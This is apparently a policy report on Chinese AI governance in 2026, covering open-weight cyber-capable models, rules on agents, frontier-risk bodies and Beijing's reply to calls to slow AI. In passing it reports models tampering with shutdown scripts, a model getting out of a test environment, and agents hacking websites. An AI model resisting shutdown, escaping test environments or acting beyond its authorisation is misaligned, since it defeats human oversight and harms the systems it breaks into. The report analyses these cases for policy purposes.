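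Officials have reasons to worry about jobs now, however much AI is to blame. Unemployment among non-students aged 16 to 24 was 18% in September 2026, compared with 5.2% for the whole urban workforce, according to UDN's *AI搶飯碗！陸開發AI新職缺 管控失業*. Colville describes how social media users threatened to boycott Lao Gan Ma, a popular chilli sauce brand, over a claim that an AI inspection system had cut its quality-control staff from 600 to 48. The company denied the claim.

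There is less sign of conflict between ministries. The General Office made the labour and planning departments jointly responsible for coordinating the work. The NDRC, the national planner, also leads AI Plus, so it has to weigh adoption against jobs itself. Funding may be a bigger problem, because the General Office named no special fund for the buffer period, and Zhang Ying notes that most companies lack JD.com's resources. The opinions only encourage a buffer period, so a small factory that can't afford one may skip it.

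### Open-weight release

Jobs lost to a badly timed AI project are a serious harm. Officials can respond by slowing the next project, but a developer that has published a model's weights can't take them back.

Beijing has good reasons to want these releases. The State Council supports a flourishing open-source ecosystem in its AI Plus opinions (*Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*), and in its opinions on employment, the General Office counts on open source to help small companies innovate. Premier Li Qiang argued at the World Internet Conference in November 2026 that open source would help countries share the benefits of AI. At the same event, ministers from 20 countries agreed to deepen cooperation on open source, according to Colville.

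The features that make open-weight models attractive also make them hard to control. Both small companies and criminals can run one cheaply and change it to suit their purposes. A DeepSeek researcher at the conference accepted that open source could amplify AI's safety problems and said the company was exploring limits on some capabilities. He rightly added that closed models carry risks too, but the owner of a closed model can at least switch it off or repair it for everyone.

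On 5 November 2026 the Chinese developer Moonshot published the weights of Kimi-K3.1 Pro, a model that finds flaws in software and writes patches for them. Moonshot had filtered dangerous material on cyberattacks out of the training data, and estimated that this lowered the model's cyber ability by 9.5 percentage points. The model still scored 81 on the company's own cybersecurity test, up from 33 for its predecessor. Moonshot concluded that better coding data in general had improved the model's cybersecurity skill.

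The internal test is weak evidence on its own, because Moonshot designed it and has a product to promote. But the independent evaluator Artificial Analysis also gave the model the highest cybersecurity score of any open-weight model, and found that it refused no questions on safety grounds. Colville infers that filtering slows but doesn't stop the growth of dangerous abilities as long as general coding ability keeps improving. One model can't establish this as a rule, but the result counts against the hope that filtering the data would solve the problem. Concordia AI and Z.ai, another Chinese developer, had suggested such filtering only in September.

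Moonshot defends the release on security grounds, saying that publishing the weights puts defensive tools in many hands rather than concentrating them "in a few proprietary systems". A hospital or a small bank, for example, might use Kimi to find flaws in its own systems before an attacker does. This argument is a fair version of the official claim that development and security support each other. Moonshot also notes that a closed American model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, still scores higher on a key benchmark, though only by three points.

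Whether releasing a model's weights improves security depends on whether defenders can fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Attackers need only one unpatched system, and many organisations take months to install updates. A developer could resolve part of the conflict between development and security by giving defenders early access to a model and publishing the weights after they had fixed the worst flaws. But a delay would not resolve all of it, because the more capable and unrestricted a model is, the more influence its release may bring China, and the worse the consequences if someone misuses it. Holding back some capabilities, as DeepSeek is considering, would make a model safer but less attractive.

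### Testing before launch

Testing is the safety measure that best fits the official claim that development and security support each other. A test delays a launch, but a company that finds a fault early may avoid an accident, and a factory manager is more likely to buy a system that someone has checked. If the model passes, the company mostly loses time, though the test also takes engineers and computing power from other work. Officials can ease both the delay and the competition for resources by paying for more test centres.

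TC260 tries to reduce the delay further with supervised trials, which it calls "sandboxes", that give companies "room for error" (容错纠错空间) with new technology. These suit a delivery robot, which can make its early mistakes in one district. They are less useful for an open-weight model, because its developer cannot limit the trial once the weights are released. For such a model, the test before release is the last chance to prevent harm, so it should be much stricter than the test for a closed model.

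Ministries could also disagree about testing, since the CAC wants fewer incidents and MIIT wants more factories using AI. The more immediate problem is that companies carry out the first assessment themselves and have a financial interest in the result. Third parties and regulators are supposed to catch what the companies miss, but Wang Zhiwei's remarks to CCTV News suggest that some of the professional tests are not yet in place.

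A model that fails testing is a hard case for the claim that development and security support each other. If engineers can repair the fault, the company loses a few more weeks. But more testing will only confirm the problem if the fault comes from the ability that makes the model worth launching.

### When the formula would fail

The claim that development and security support each other fails when the capability that would give China the lead is itself the danger. Officials could then remove the danger only by giving up the benefit.

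Kimi-K3.1 Pro comes close to this. Companies want its general coding skill, and its skill at finding software flaws seems to have come with it. The claim that development and security support each other may still hold here, because defenders can use the same skill to repair software. The claim would be much harder to defend for a model that helped people make biological weapons, because a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software patch.

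Recursive self-improvement would be an even harder test of this claim. A country whose AI systems could do most of the research on their successors might pull well ahead of its rivals. If TC260's worry about such progress proved right, regulators would be writing rules for systems whose abilities they couldn't foresee, and the longer they waited to understand one system, the more of the country's lead they would give up.

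If security really is a minimum requirement, officials should stop such a project. TC260's first principle supports this by calling for prompt measures against risks to "human survival and development". But the framework is voluntary, and officials who believed Chen about "close-quarters combat" would also see stopping unilaterally as a threat to national security.

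## What official concern has changed in law and practice

People outside the leadership can check what the Chinese government has already done about AI risk, though they cannot know whether it would halt a dangerous AI project. Worried leaders would first voice concern and then assign someone to deal with it. Officials would then write rules, enforce them, and finally constrain the development of frontier models, even if this made the 2030 goal harder to reach. Each step demands more of the government than the one before, so it is also better evidence of worry.

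The table places the main measures on this ladder, using the furthest step for which there is clear public evidence.

| Measure | Legal force | Furthest step | Main harm addressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generative AI measures (2023) and labelling rules (2025) | Binding | Rule enforced | Banned or deceptive content |
| Amended Cybersecurity Law (January 2026) | Law | Task assigned, as far as AI is concerned | AI risks in general |
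| Ethics review measures (2026) | Binding, on trial | Rule written | Effects on behaviour, emotions and health |
| Rules on human-like services (July 2026) | Binding | Rule written | Psychological harm to users |
| Opinions on AI agents (May 2026) | Policy document | Task assigned | Agents that exceed their authority |
| Mandatory standard on agents | None until it takes effect | Task assigned | Insecure agents |
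| Comprehensive AI law | None yet | Task assigned | Undecided |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | None | Concern voiced | Catastrophic risk |
| Frontier risk report (September 2026) | None | Concern voiced | Attacks on infrastructure, loss of control |

No measure has reached the last step, and the two aimed most directly at catastrophic risk are still on the first.

### How the 2023 rules became looser

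China's first binding rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to anyone who offers the public in mainland China a service that generates text, images, audio or video. The rules, available in English as AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), require providers to use lawful sources of training data, protect users' personal information and keep out banned content, including incitement to subversion. If providers find illegal content, they must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

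Under Article 17, providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. This duty depends on a service's possible influence on the public, so it covers a weak chatbot with millions of users but not a far more capable model that a company uses only in-house.

The CAC had first proposed much stricter rules. The table compares the final rules with its April 2023 draft, AGORA's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023).

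| | Draft, April 2023 | Final, July 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Research, development and use, as well as public services | Services to the public only |
| Security assessment | Before any public service | Only for services that could sway or mobilise the public |
| Training data | Provider must ensure it is true and accurate | Provider must take "effective measures" to improve it |
| Banned output | Retrain within three months to prevent a repeat | Correct and report promptly, with no deadline for retraining |
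| Fines | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan where other laws set no penalty | None of its own |

Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, think several of the changes in the final version came from comments by companies such as Baidu and SenseTime, legal experts, and research institutes linked to MIIT. Six other agencies, including MIIT and the NDRC, joined the CAC in issuing that version, which added three articles promoting innovation. Bloomberg's *China Unveils Final Version of Generative AI Rules* (2023) interpreted the loosening as an acknowledgement that China had to compete for global leadership in AI. Ministries usually settle the trade-off between caution and leadership before anything is public, so it is seldom this easy to see.

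Some of what the drafters removed was unworkable. As Sun and Zeng point out, a developer that trains a model on much of the internet can't guarantee that every page is true. The drafters also removed fines, but the maximum was only about $14,500, and the authorities kept the power to suspend a service, which a large company would fear far more. On Sun and Zeng's reading, the final rules are stricter in one respect, because inspectors can demand the training data itself, while the draft required only a description.

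The change in scope matters much more for frontier risk. The final rules exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. This exemption does little to weaken control over what people see online. But a model that deceives its evaluators or helps to build a more capable successor will probably do so first inside the developer's own laboratory. The 2023 rules therefore leave the recursive self-improvement that TC260 warns about almost entirely unregulated.

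The 2023 measures only refer providers to earlier rules on deepfakes for labelling. Separate rules that took effect in September 2025 require services that generate content to add a noticeable label and a hidden one in the file's metadata, and require platforms that spread the content to check for them. Labelling is a sensible answer to faked videos of leaders, but it does not affect what a model can do.

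### Newer binding rules

The amended Cybersecurity Law has the highest legal rank of any measure in the table, but its AI provisions are thin. People's Daily's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* summarises them as support for basic research, better ethics rules, closer risk monitoring and stronger safety oversight. The provisions give these tasks to the state and give ministries a firmer legal basis for future rules, but they don't specify what developers should test.

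The rules on human-like services, such as chatbots that act as a friend or partner, are much more specific. Five agencies, led by the CAC, published them on 10 April 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins, and they took effect on 15 July. Article 8 prohibits content that encourages, glorifies or implies self-harm or suicide, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*. Article 13 requires providers to promptly identify risks to a user and respond, and Article 19 requires them to make it easy to leave the conversation. The December 2025 draft covered only services for the public in mainland China, not in-house use or products for overseas users, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*.

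These rules seem to have hurt companies commercially. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, visited in the summer of 2026, and many technology companies told her they were worried about complying. Some had removed their AI agents from app stores. She also says that some Chinese rules go further than Western ones. This is good evidence that Beijing will restrict a popular product for reasons other than censorship, although the danger here is to lonely users and has little to do with frontier models.

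The ethics review measures of 2026 apply earlier, at the research stage. Organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up an ethics committee and review the work, according to Latham & Watkins. Experts must also review some high-risk activities, which makes this the closest thing in Chinese rules to a check on a system before anyone uses it. But the activities that Latham & Watkins describes are high-risk because they affect people's behaviour, emotions or health, so a model that is unusually good at hacking would not obviously qualify.

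Courts may eventually put more pressure on developers than some of these rules do. Sacks reports that in September 2026 the Supreme People's Court ruled that producers and sellers of AI systems can be liable for harm to people or property, in cases ranging from driverless cars to price discrimination. Academics with government links have proposed that providers should also have to prove they were not at fault. Liability gives companies a reason to test for dangers that no regulator has listed. But courts can impose it only after harm has occurred, and they could not remedy a large enough disaster.

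### Agents

The opinions on AI agents, which the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT issued on 8 May 2026, deal more directly with the problem of control. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* translates them in full. The agencies want clear boundaries between decisions only the user can make, decisions an agent can make with the user's authorisation, and decisions it can make alone. They also want users to always keep the right to know what an agent has decided and the final say over it. The opinions don't assign particular decisions to these groups, so whether an agent may, for example, pay a bill without asking is still undecided.

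How strictly officials treat an agent will depend on where people use it and how much harm it could do. In sensitive sectors, the CAC and the relevant regulators are to decide where agents are allowed, and to use measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. For office work and entertainment, companies will mostly assess themselves. Recalls would be a serious power, since an official could pull a faulty agent out of hospitals. But under the opinions, officials are to apply these measures according to laws, regulations and standards, many of which don't exist yet for agents.

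The passage on improper behaviour by agents sets a research priority, though some press reports, including The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, took it as a duty on developers to block such behaviour. In the translation, the passage comes under the heading "Improving the Agent Toolchain" and calls for the development of tools that would make blocking possible. The warning about "loss of operational control" is also part of an item on security research.

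The rest of the document is largely about deploying agents in fields from manufacturing to the courts and public security. Geopolitechs sums up the approach as "deploy first, govern along the way". It says many Chinese experts find catastrophic scenarios about agents overstated, because people can always limit an agent's computing power, credit and permissions, or shut it down. The first three are good limits, but shutdown is less reassuring, given TC260's own account of models that tampered with their shutdown scripts.

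China is slowly preparing a binding rule on AI agents. On 27 June 2026 the Standardization Administration of China opened work on 29 mandatory standards in its *国家标准委关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026). The first covers basic security requirements for agents, and others cover heated tobacco, hedge trimmers and electric wheelchairs. The CAC, listed under its Party name, is in charge of the agent standard and has delegated the work to TC260. The three named drafters are China Mobile, an electronics standards institute and the national computer emergency response centre. None is a leading model developer such as DeepSeek or Moonshot.

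The agents standard has an 18-month schedule, the longest of the 29, which runs to the end of 2027. It is also the only one for which the authority ordered an English edition, probably because it hopes foreigners will take an interest. The notice gives no technical requirements. The official English title refers to "artificial intelligence agent application", so the standard may cover how people deploy agents but not how developers train the underlying models.

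Meanwhile, the standards bodies are producing documents that companies can choose to follow:

- TC260 issued security guidelines for organisations that deploy or use agents on 1 July 2026, as Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee issued security guidelines* reports.
- From 29 July to 12 August, it consulted on a guide to how agents should interact securely, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee opened consultation*. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) notes that this would take Chinese AI governance beyond content moderation and training data.
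- Eight documents on connecting agents to one another cover matters such as identity codes and the use of tools. Ma, in *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, describes them as guidance.
- A proposed standard on how agents process data would have two people verify some high-impact operations, such as those involving critical infrastructure, according to SESEC's *Overview of TC260 First Standards Week 2026* (2026).

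The last idea is the most promising for preventing loss of control, because it would give people a chance to stop an AI agent before it takes an irreversible action. Like the rest of the list, it is not yet mandatory.

### The AI law that keeps accelerating

In May 2023 the State Council listed a draft AI law among its legislative priorities for the year, according to *China*, a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. The draft was also in the 2024 plan. According to Geopolitechs, the law professor Zhang Linghan pointed out in *Legal Daily* that the 2025 plan no longer listed a draft for submission to the legislature and included only a promise to advance legislation for the "sound development" of AI. The Economist reported that the law had dropped off the 2024 agenda, but it may have meant the legislature's agenda rather than the State Council's plan.

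The 2026 plan is more strongly worded but no more specific. In the preface, the State Council promised to accelerate "comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of artificial intelligence", as translated in National Law Review's *China's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026). The 14 draft laws it planned to submit that year included amendments to the laws on water, lawyers and earthquakes, but none was about AI.

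Chinese officials promised to speed up AI legislation at least four times between May and November 2026. After the State Council did so in its plan, Wu Zeng, a vice minister of justice, called comprehensive AI legislation a priority, according to Global Times' *China to speed up legislation on development of AI, low-altitude economy*. In August a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. After an NDRC briefing on 3 November, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China would accelerate "foundational and comprehensive" AI legislation but still had no unified national law.

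Three days later, the legislature's standing committee finished a session in which it adopted several laws, including ones on cross-border corruption and Antarctica, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). On AI, it ratified the agreement setting up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. The legislature has therefore approved the agreement before passing any domestic AI law.

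The legislature seems less hurried than the ministries. In March its chairman, Zhao Leji, promised only to step up research on AI legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). In April Wang Hongyu, an official at the legislature, published an article that MLex interpreted as a sign of a tailored approach in *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026). If lawmakers prefer to legislate piece by piece, the "comprehensive legislation" might consist of several laws.

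The State Council's preface mentions data, computing power, algorithms, intellectual property, network security, supply chains and key uses of AI. It doesn't mention frontier models or catastrophic risk, though rules on algorithms or computing power could cover them. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a second-hand summary of news reports from early November, describes planned safety standards that would apply from development to deployment and address AI escaping human control. These standards would close the gap left by the 2023 exemption for research, but the summary identifies no timetable or finished rules.

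### Bodies and companies working on frontier risk

The China AI Safety and Development Association is China's self-described counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others have set up. It launched in February 2025, alongside an international AI summit in Paris. Its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts development before safety, reversing the order in the English name.

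*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) draws on dozens of interviews. It describes the institute as a network of existing institutions, centred on Tsinghua University, that mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, the Chinese one did not appear to be set up to test frontier models itself, though several of its members do, including CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Some tests check for output that harms China's image, and others check whether a model could help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues warn that the nature and quality of this work are sometimes unclear.

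The experts behind the association seem sincerely worried about catastrophe, but Singer and colleagues think the government supports it mainly because it wants to take part in global discussions. The association can't require anything of developers, so it doesn't hinder the 2030 goal, and its existence is weak evidence of how worried the leaders are. It may still be useful, because if the leaders decide to test frontier models, they will need people who already know how.

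A CAC-linked report on frontier AI risk came out in September 2026, soon after TC260's new framework. Sacks writes that at first glance a reader could easily mistake it for an American or European memo on AI safety. It covers risks ranging from attacks on energy, transport and healthcare to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It calls for evaluations before deployment, followed by monitoring and verification. The link to the CAC makes the report more significant than an academic paper, since the CAC could turn its recommendations, which are not currently binding, into rules.

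Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone further than most in specifying what would count as too dangerous. In July 2025, it published a risk management framework with Concordia AI that sets two kinds of threshold. "Yellow lines" are early warnings, and "red lines" mark risks that developers should not accept. China's binding rules lack capability thresholds of this kind, but the framework is voluntary, as are the industry pledges that Chinese companies have signed since December 2024.

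Company practice varies a good deal. Moonshot filtered the training data for Kimi-K3.1 Pro and published an estimate of the effect, while DeepSeek is still only exploring limits on its models' capabilities. Colville reports that Alibaba's Qwen models, unlike Kimi-K3.1 Pro, decline some questions on safety grounds.

Developers can also have good reasons not to restrict a model. Hugging Face, a model repository, used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026. It said that more tightly restricted American models had been less useful, according to The Straits Times. A Chinese developer could reasonably conclude that refusing hacking questions would lose it customers who work in network security. As long as restraint is voluntary, the companies that restrict their models most may lose business.

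### What officials have enforced

Officials enforce the rules on content. Sun and Zeng write that by 4 September 2023, less than a month after the generative AI measures took effect, 11 companies had reportedly completed their filings and received approval to offer services to the public. In June 2025 the CAC announced that the first stage of a campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products.

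Officials publicise similar individual cases. People's Daily reports that police in Taizhou detained a man for using AI to spread a false story that two officials had been punished. A Shanghai court sentenced two people to prison, one for four years and the other for 18 months, for developing an AI app that produced obscene content for profit. Both appealed. The CAC penalised accounts that used AI to imitate public figures in misleading advertisements. Sacks writes that courts have also ruled in favour of people who lost their jobs to AI.

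These figures and cases show that China has the staff and the will to police AI, but not how many models failed an assessment or what the assessors found. According to AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, an assessment under the 2023 measures should cover the training data, the model and the provider's safety measures. Only the company and the regulator know the results for particular frontier models, so a model might have been held back for a reason that outsiders don't know.

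### Whether any rule has held back a frontier model

None of the binding measures described here sets a capability threshold, such as a level of hacking skill or an amount of computing power, above which extra duties apply. None clearly requires companies to test for dangerous capabilities before training or releasing a model. TC260 considers a system's level of intelligence when grading risk, but only in its voluntary framework. There is no confirmed case of Chinese regulators delaying a frontier model because of its capabilities rather than the content it might produce.

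Two Moonshot models would have given Chinese officials a clear case for stopping a developer over hacking ability, if they had wanted to. In August 2026, Kimi K3 bypassed a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times, whose report mentions no action by Chinese regulators. A senior CAC official warned about very similar behaviour a few weeks later. In November, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi-K3.1 Pro, which has strong hacking skills, on the last day of a conference that the CAC co-hosted and whose main theme was open source.

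Chinese officials can act quickly on AI when they want to. In April 2026 they blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal. China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents* takes this as a sign that Beijing now treats agents as strategically sensitive. The intervention is a good example of the wider sense of *anquan*, which covers security as well as safety, because it kept the technology under Chinese control but did not make it safer.

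China could check for dangerous capabilities largely through an existing process. Companies already have to assess and file many of their public AI services, and the CAC could add tests for hacking, biological weapons and evasion of control. Several members of the China AI Safety and Development Association already run such tests. Extending the tests to models that companies use only in-house would be harder, because the government would have to withdraw part of the exemption it gave developers in 2023.

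## How Beijing has answered calls to slow frontier AI

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the US company Anthropic, argued in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier" for deliberately limiting the speed of frontier AI development so that safeguards can keep up. He wanted China to take part in this "pacing", which would require more caution than any Chinese rule does. Until then, Chinese leaders had mostly chosen when and how to talk about AI risk. Amodei was asking them to accept slower development, so their responses between September and December are the clearest test so far of how they weigh concern about AI risk against their ambition to lead the world in AI.

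### One essay and two replies

Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down, according to *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. He wrote that slowing AI development worldwide would require cooperation with China. But he wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger", and he wanted Washington to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. A Chinese official could fairly read this as a request that China slow down alongside the United States while staying behind it.

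The two countries were already in a dispute over AI. A few days earlier, the FBI and two other US agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, which means training other models on their outputs. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of pursuing a monopoly.

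On 13 September the *Global Times* dismissed Amodei's essay as "packed with containment provisions targeting China". A day later, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance. On 15 September Guo called for prompt safeguards to keep AI from getting out of control.

The reporters' questions help reconcile the two replies. PTI reports that the second day's questions were about AI experts' warnings of the technology's dangers. The first day's question was about an essay that also presented China as a danger. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026) mentions Amodei's argument that a Chinese advantage would threaten US national security. Guo was therefore probably complaining at least partly about fear of China. The complaint about "confrontation and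 vicious competition" also concerns rivalry between countries. But he did not say whose fears he meant, and he could have chosen a clearer word if he had wanted to exclude warnings about AI itself.

On the first day Guo asked all parties to promote "open and inclusive development", and on the second he asked for a global framework in which the United Nations plays the main role. He did not say in either reported reply that China would refuse to slow down, but he was probably declining the proposal by talking about a different one, as diplomats often do.

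### From Washington to Shenzhen

Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met at the White House on 24 September. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi urged AI safeguards and Trump resisted curbs. Geo News' *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) reported that the White House then announced that the two countries would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The summit's other result on AI was a dialogue between the two countries on the technology's risks.

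An incident channel could be useful even if neither country slows down. OpenAI has admitted that its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power company in the same way, officials in Beijing would need to know within hours whether it was an accident or an attack.

The two governments did not settle what to call the technology. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). In the Chinese account of their next meeting, Xi still talked about artificial intelligence. The choice of term could affect what an agreement covers, because "super intelligence" usually means AI far more capable than people. An agreement that uses the term in that sense might not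 apply to any existing system, while one that uses it as a new name for AI might apply to every chatbot.

Officials were supposed to work out the details of the channel at the November Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Analysts did not expect a breakthrough, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026), an AFP report. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

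Xi and Trump talked for about an hour on 19 November. According to China's readout, Xi asked for more communication and coordination to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that the readout included a pledge by both sides to cooperate more on AI, and that Washington had not yet published its own account.

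Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave a more specific version on television. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), he said the leaders had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI", the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence, and that SI should not act autonomously in major military actions. That would be a real commitment if both governments confirmed it, but the Chinese account, while consistent with Bessent's, doesn't mention the military.

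BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. This is weak evidence because the outlet mostly collects news from other sources and the phrase does not appear in the Chinese account. The article also reported that Trump and Xi had discussed superintelligence without going into its definition. On the day of the meeting, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two men as still far apart on rules.

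It is unclear whether the dialogue on AI risks has met. The Indian newspaper Free Press Journal, relaying a December *South China Morning Post* article, says that the status of both the dialogue and the incident mechanism is unclear, and that Bessent and China's vice-premier He Lifeng did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on the subject in Shenzhen. Officials could have met privately or at a lower level. Trade talks have moved faster, or at least more visibly. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, the two countries' new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and the two presidents were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

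### What APEC produced

Before China hosted the 2026 APEC summit, EconoTimes' *China Seeks APEC Leaders’ Deal on Shenzhen Declaration Next Week* (2026) reported that China wanted the summit to produce practical results on AI. On 19 November the leaders adopted a text that Xinhua's *Full text* (2026) calls the "Shenzhen Outlook". ABC Color's *Seguridad energética o cadenas de suministro, las claves de la cumbre* (2026) reports that, on AI governance, the text does little more than praise APEC's efforts to "advance discussions".

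*APEC「深圳展望」出爐 提供應鏈韌性、AI合作等方向* (2026), from Taiwan's UDN, reports that the leaders endorsed work on an APEC AI initiative for 2026 to 2030 and adopted a statement on using new technologies to support jobs. They also said governments should deal with data leaks, online fraud and malicious uses of AI. These are all problems of people misusing a tool, and the article doesn't mention the pace of frontier development or AI escaping control.

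APEC economies struggled to agree even on this. On the eve of adoption, Taiwan's delegation said they still disagreed about concepts and terms, including "AI" and "SI", though it warned against treating the disagreement simply as a fight between China and the United States. The leaders also called the text an "outlook" instead of the usual "declaration". A source told Reuters that China, as host, had chosen the new name, so the title alone does not show that the talks failed.

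Some reports made the result sound bigger. City News Service's *APEC Leaders Adopt Shenzhen Outlook on Trade Digitalization, Supply Chains, AI* (2026), from Shanghai, described a four-year roadmap that included AI governance, but noted that APEC's framework is voluntary and non-binding. TASS's *APEC economies support use of AI by small businesses* reported that the member economies had pledged to keep AI "controllable and reliable", but that pledge came from the Shenzhen Initiative of APEC's business summit, not from the document the leaders adopted.

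### The Hong Kong forum

Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published essays on 30 November, according to a Turkish report, DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Both said their companies had slowed internal development in recent months, and Altman said this had hurt OpenAI's competitive position. Amodei proposed five principles for AI laws, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

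Days later, several senior Chinese experts discussed the essays at a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. The government adviser Gao Wen said there that "development is paramount", but he wanted regulators to restrict systems that could exceed their original design or rewrite their own goals, and otherwise to concentrate on making AI trustworthy.

Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, opposed slowing down AI and said that evidence and market forces should set its pace, not powerful people with vested interests. He also wanted companies to be required to report AI incidents. Free Press Journal reported that the panellists agreed the industry was already dealing with recursive self-improvement, so they disagreed with Amodei more about the remedy than about the danger.

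None of these experts was speaking for the government, but their position was close to Guo's, and both Gao and Xue Lan, the moderator, advise official bodies. It would be a little surprising for an adviser of Gao's standing to reject a slowdown so firmly in public if Beijing had been preparing to accept one.

### What Beijing refused and what it accepted

The table below separates the proposals that people often run together under the heading of "slowing AI".

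| Proposal | Beijing's answer | Result by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A general slowdown of frontier AI | The foreign ministry did not take it up, and a state newspaper and advisers rejected the American calls | None |
| US chip controls, which Amodei wanted to keep alongside pacing | Opposed | Washington tightened them in November |
| A dialogue on AI risks | Accepted | Agreed, but unclear whether it has met |
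| Notification of AI incidents | Accepted | Agreed, but status unclear |
| Human control of AI | Accepted, and raised by Xi himself | A shared principle with no public test for it |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Accepted, in Bessent's account | Not mentioned in the Chinese account |

None of the items Beijing accepted would require a Chinese company to delay training or releasing a model. They could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, and an incident channel might matter more in a crisis than a vague promise to slow down. But they show only that Beijing is concerned enough to take precautions that require little sacrifice.

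### The Chinese case against slowing

A country that trails in AI has reason to distrust a slowdown, because it might stay in second place permanently. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" that Beijing has no interest in jeopardising after years of narrowing the gap. *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), a News International article that draws on interviews by the Guardian, quotes him as saying that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause designed by US companies. Su is an outside analyst, and Guo did not use this argument in his replies. However, Amodei made the argument easy to believe by writing that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible".

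The effect on the follower depends on the kind of slowdown. If both countries had to improve their models at the same slow rate, the gap would stay roughly the same. But if both agreed not to build models above a certain level of ability, the leader would reach that limit first and the follower could catch up. A limit on recursive self-improvement could also help China, because the first country to automate its AI research might otherwise gain a large lead. So a follower could have good reasons to want its rival to slow down. But Amodei's remark about the size of the lead suggests he would not want a limit that let China catch up.

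The *Global Times* argued instead that safety is a pretext for containment. Its editorial said that the essay only appeared to be about global AI security and was really a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, who is not a Chinese official, makes the point more carefully, asking what cooperation would look like if the United States wants China's help with frontier safety while restricting its access to advanced computing power.

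Lee's question is hard to answer, and the chip rules of 16 November made it harder. But Amodei stated both aims openly, so "pretext" is the wrong word. He might sincerely fear runaway AI and also want the United States to win. His company says it has slowed down, and slowing itself down would do little to hold back a competitor. The danger also doesn't depend on his motives. Two days after his essay, TC260, the Chinese standards committee, published warnings about models escaping test environments and AI improving itself. The researcher Gabriel Wagner told the Guardian that the two sides had "more common ground than people might assume".

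Guo said that no single country or enterprise could develop effective solutions alone and that the United Nations should have the main role. This is a reasonable objection to letting the heads of a few American companies, who are unelected and stand to profit from the rules, set the pace for everyone. An accident would also harm many countries that build no frontier models.

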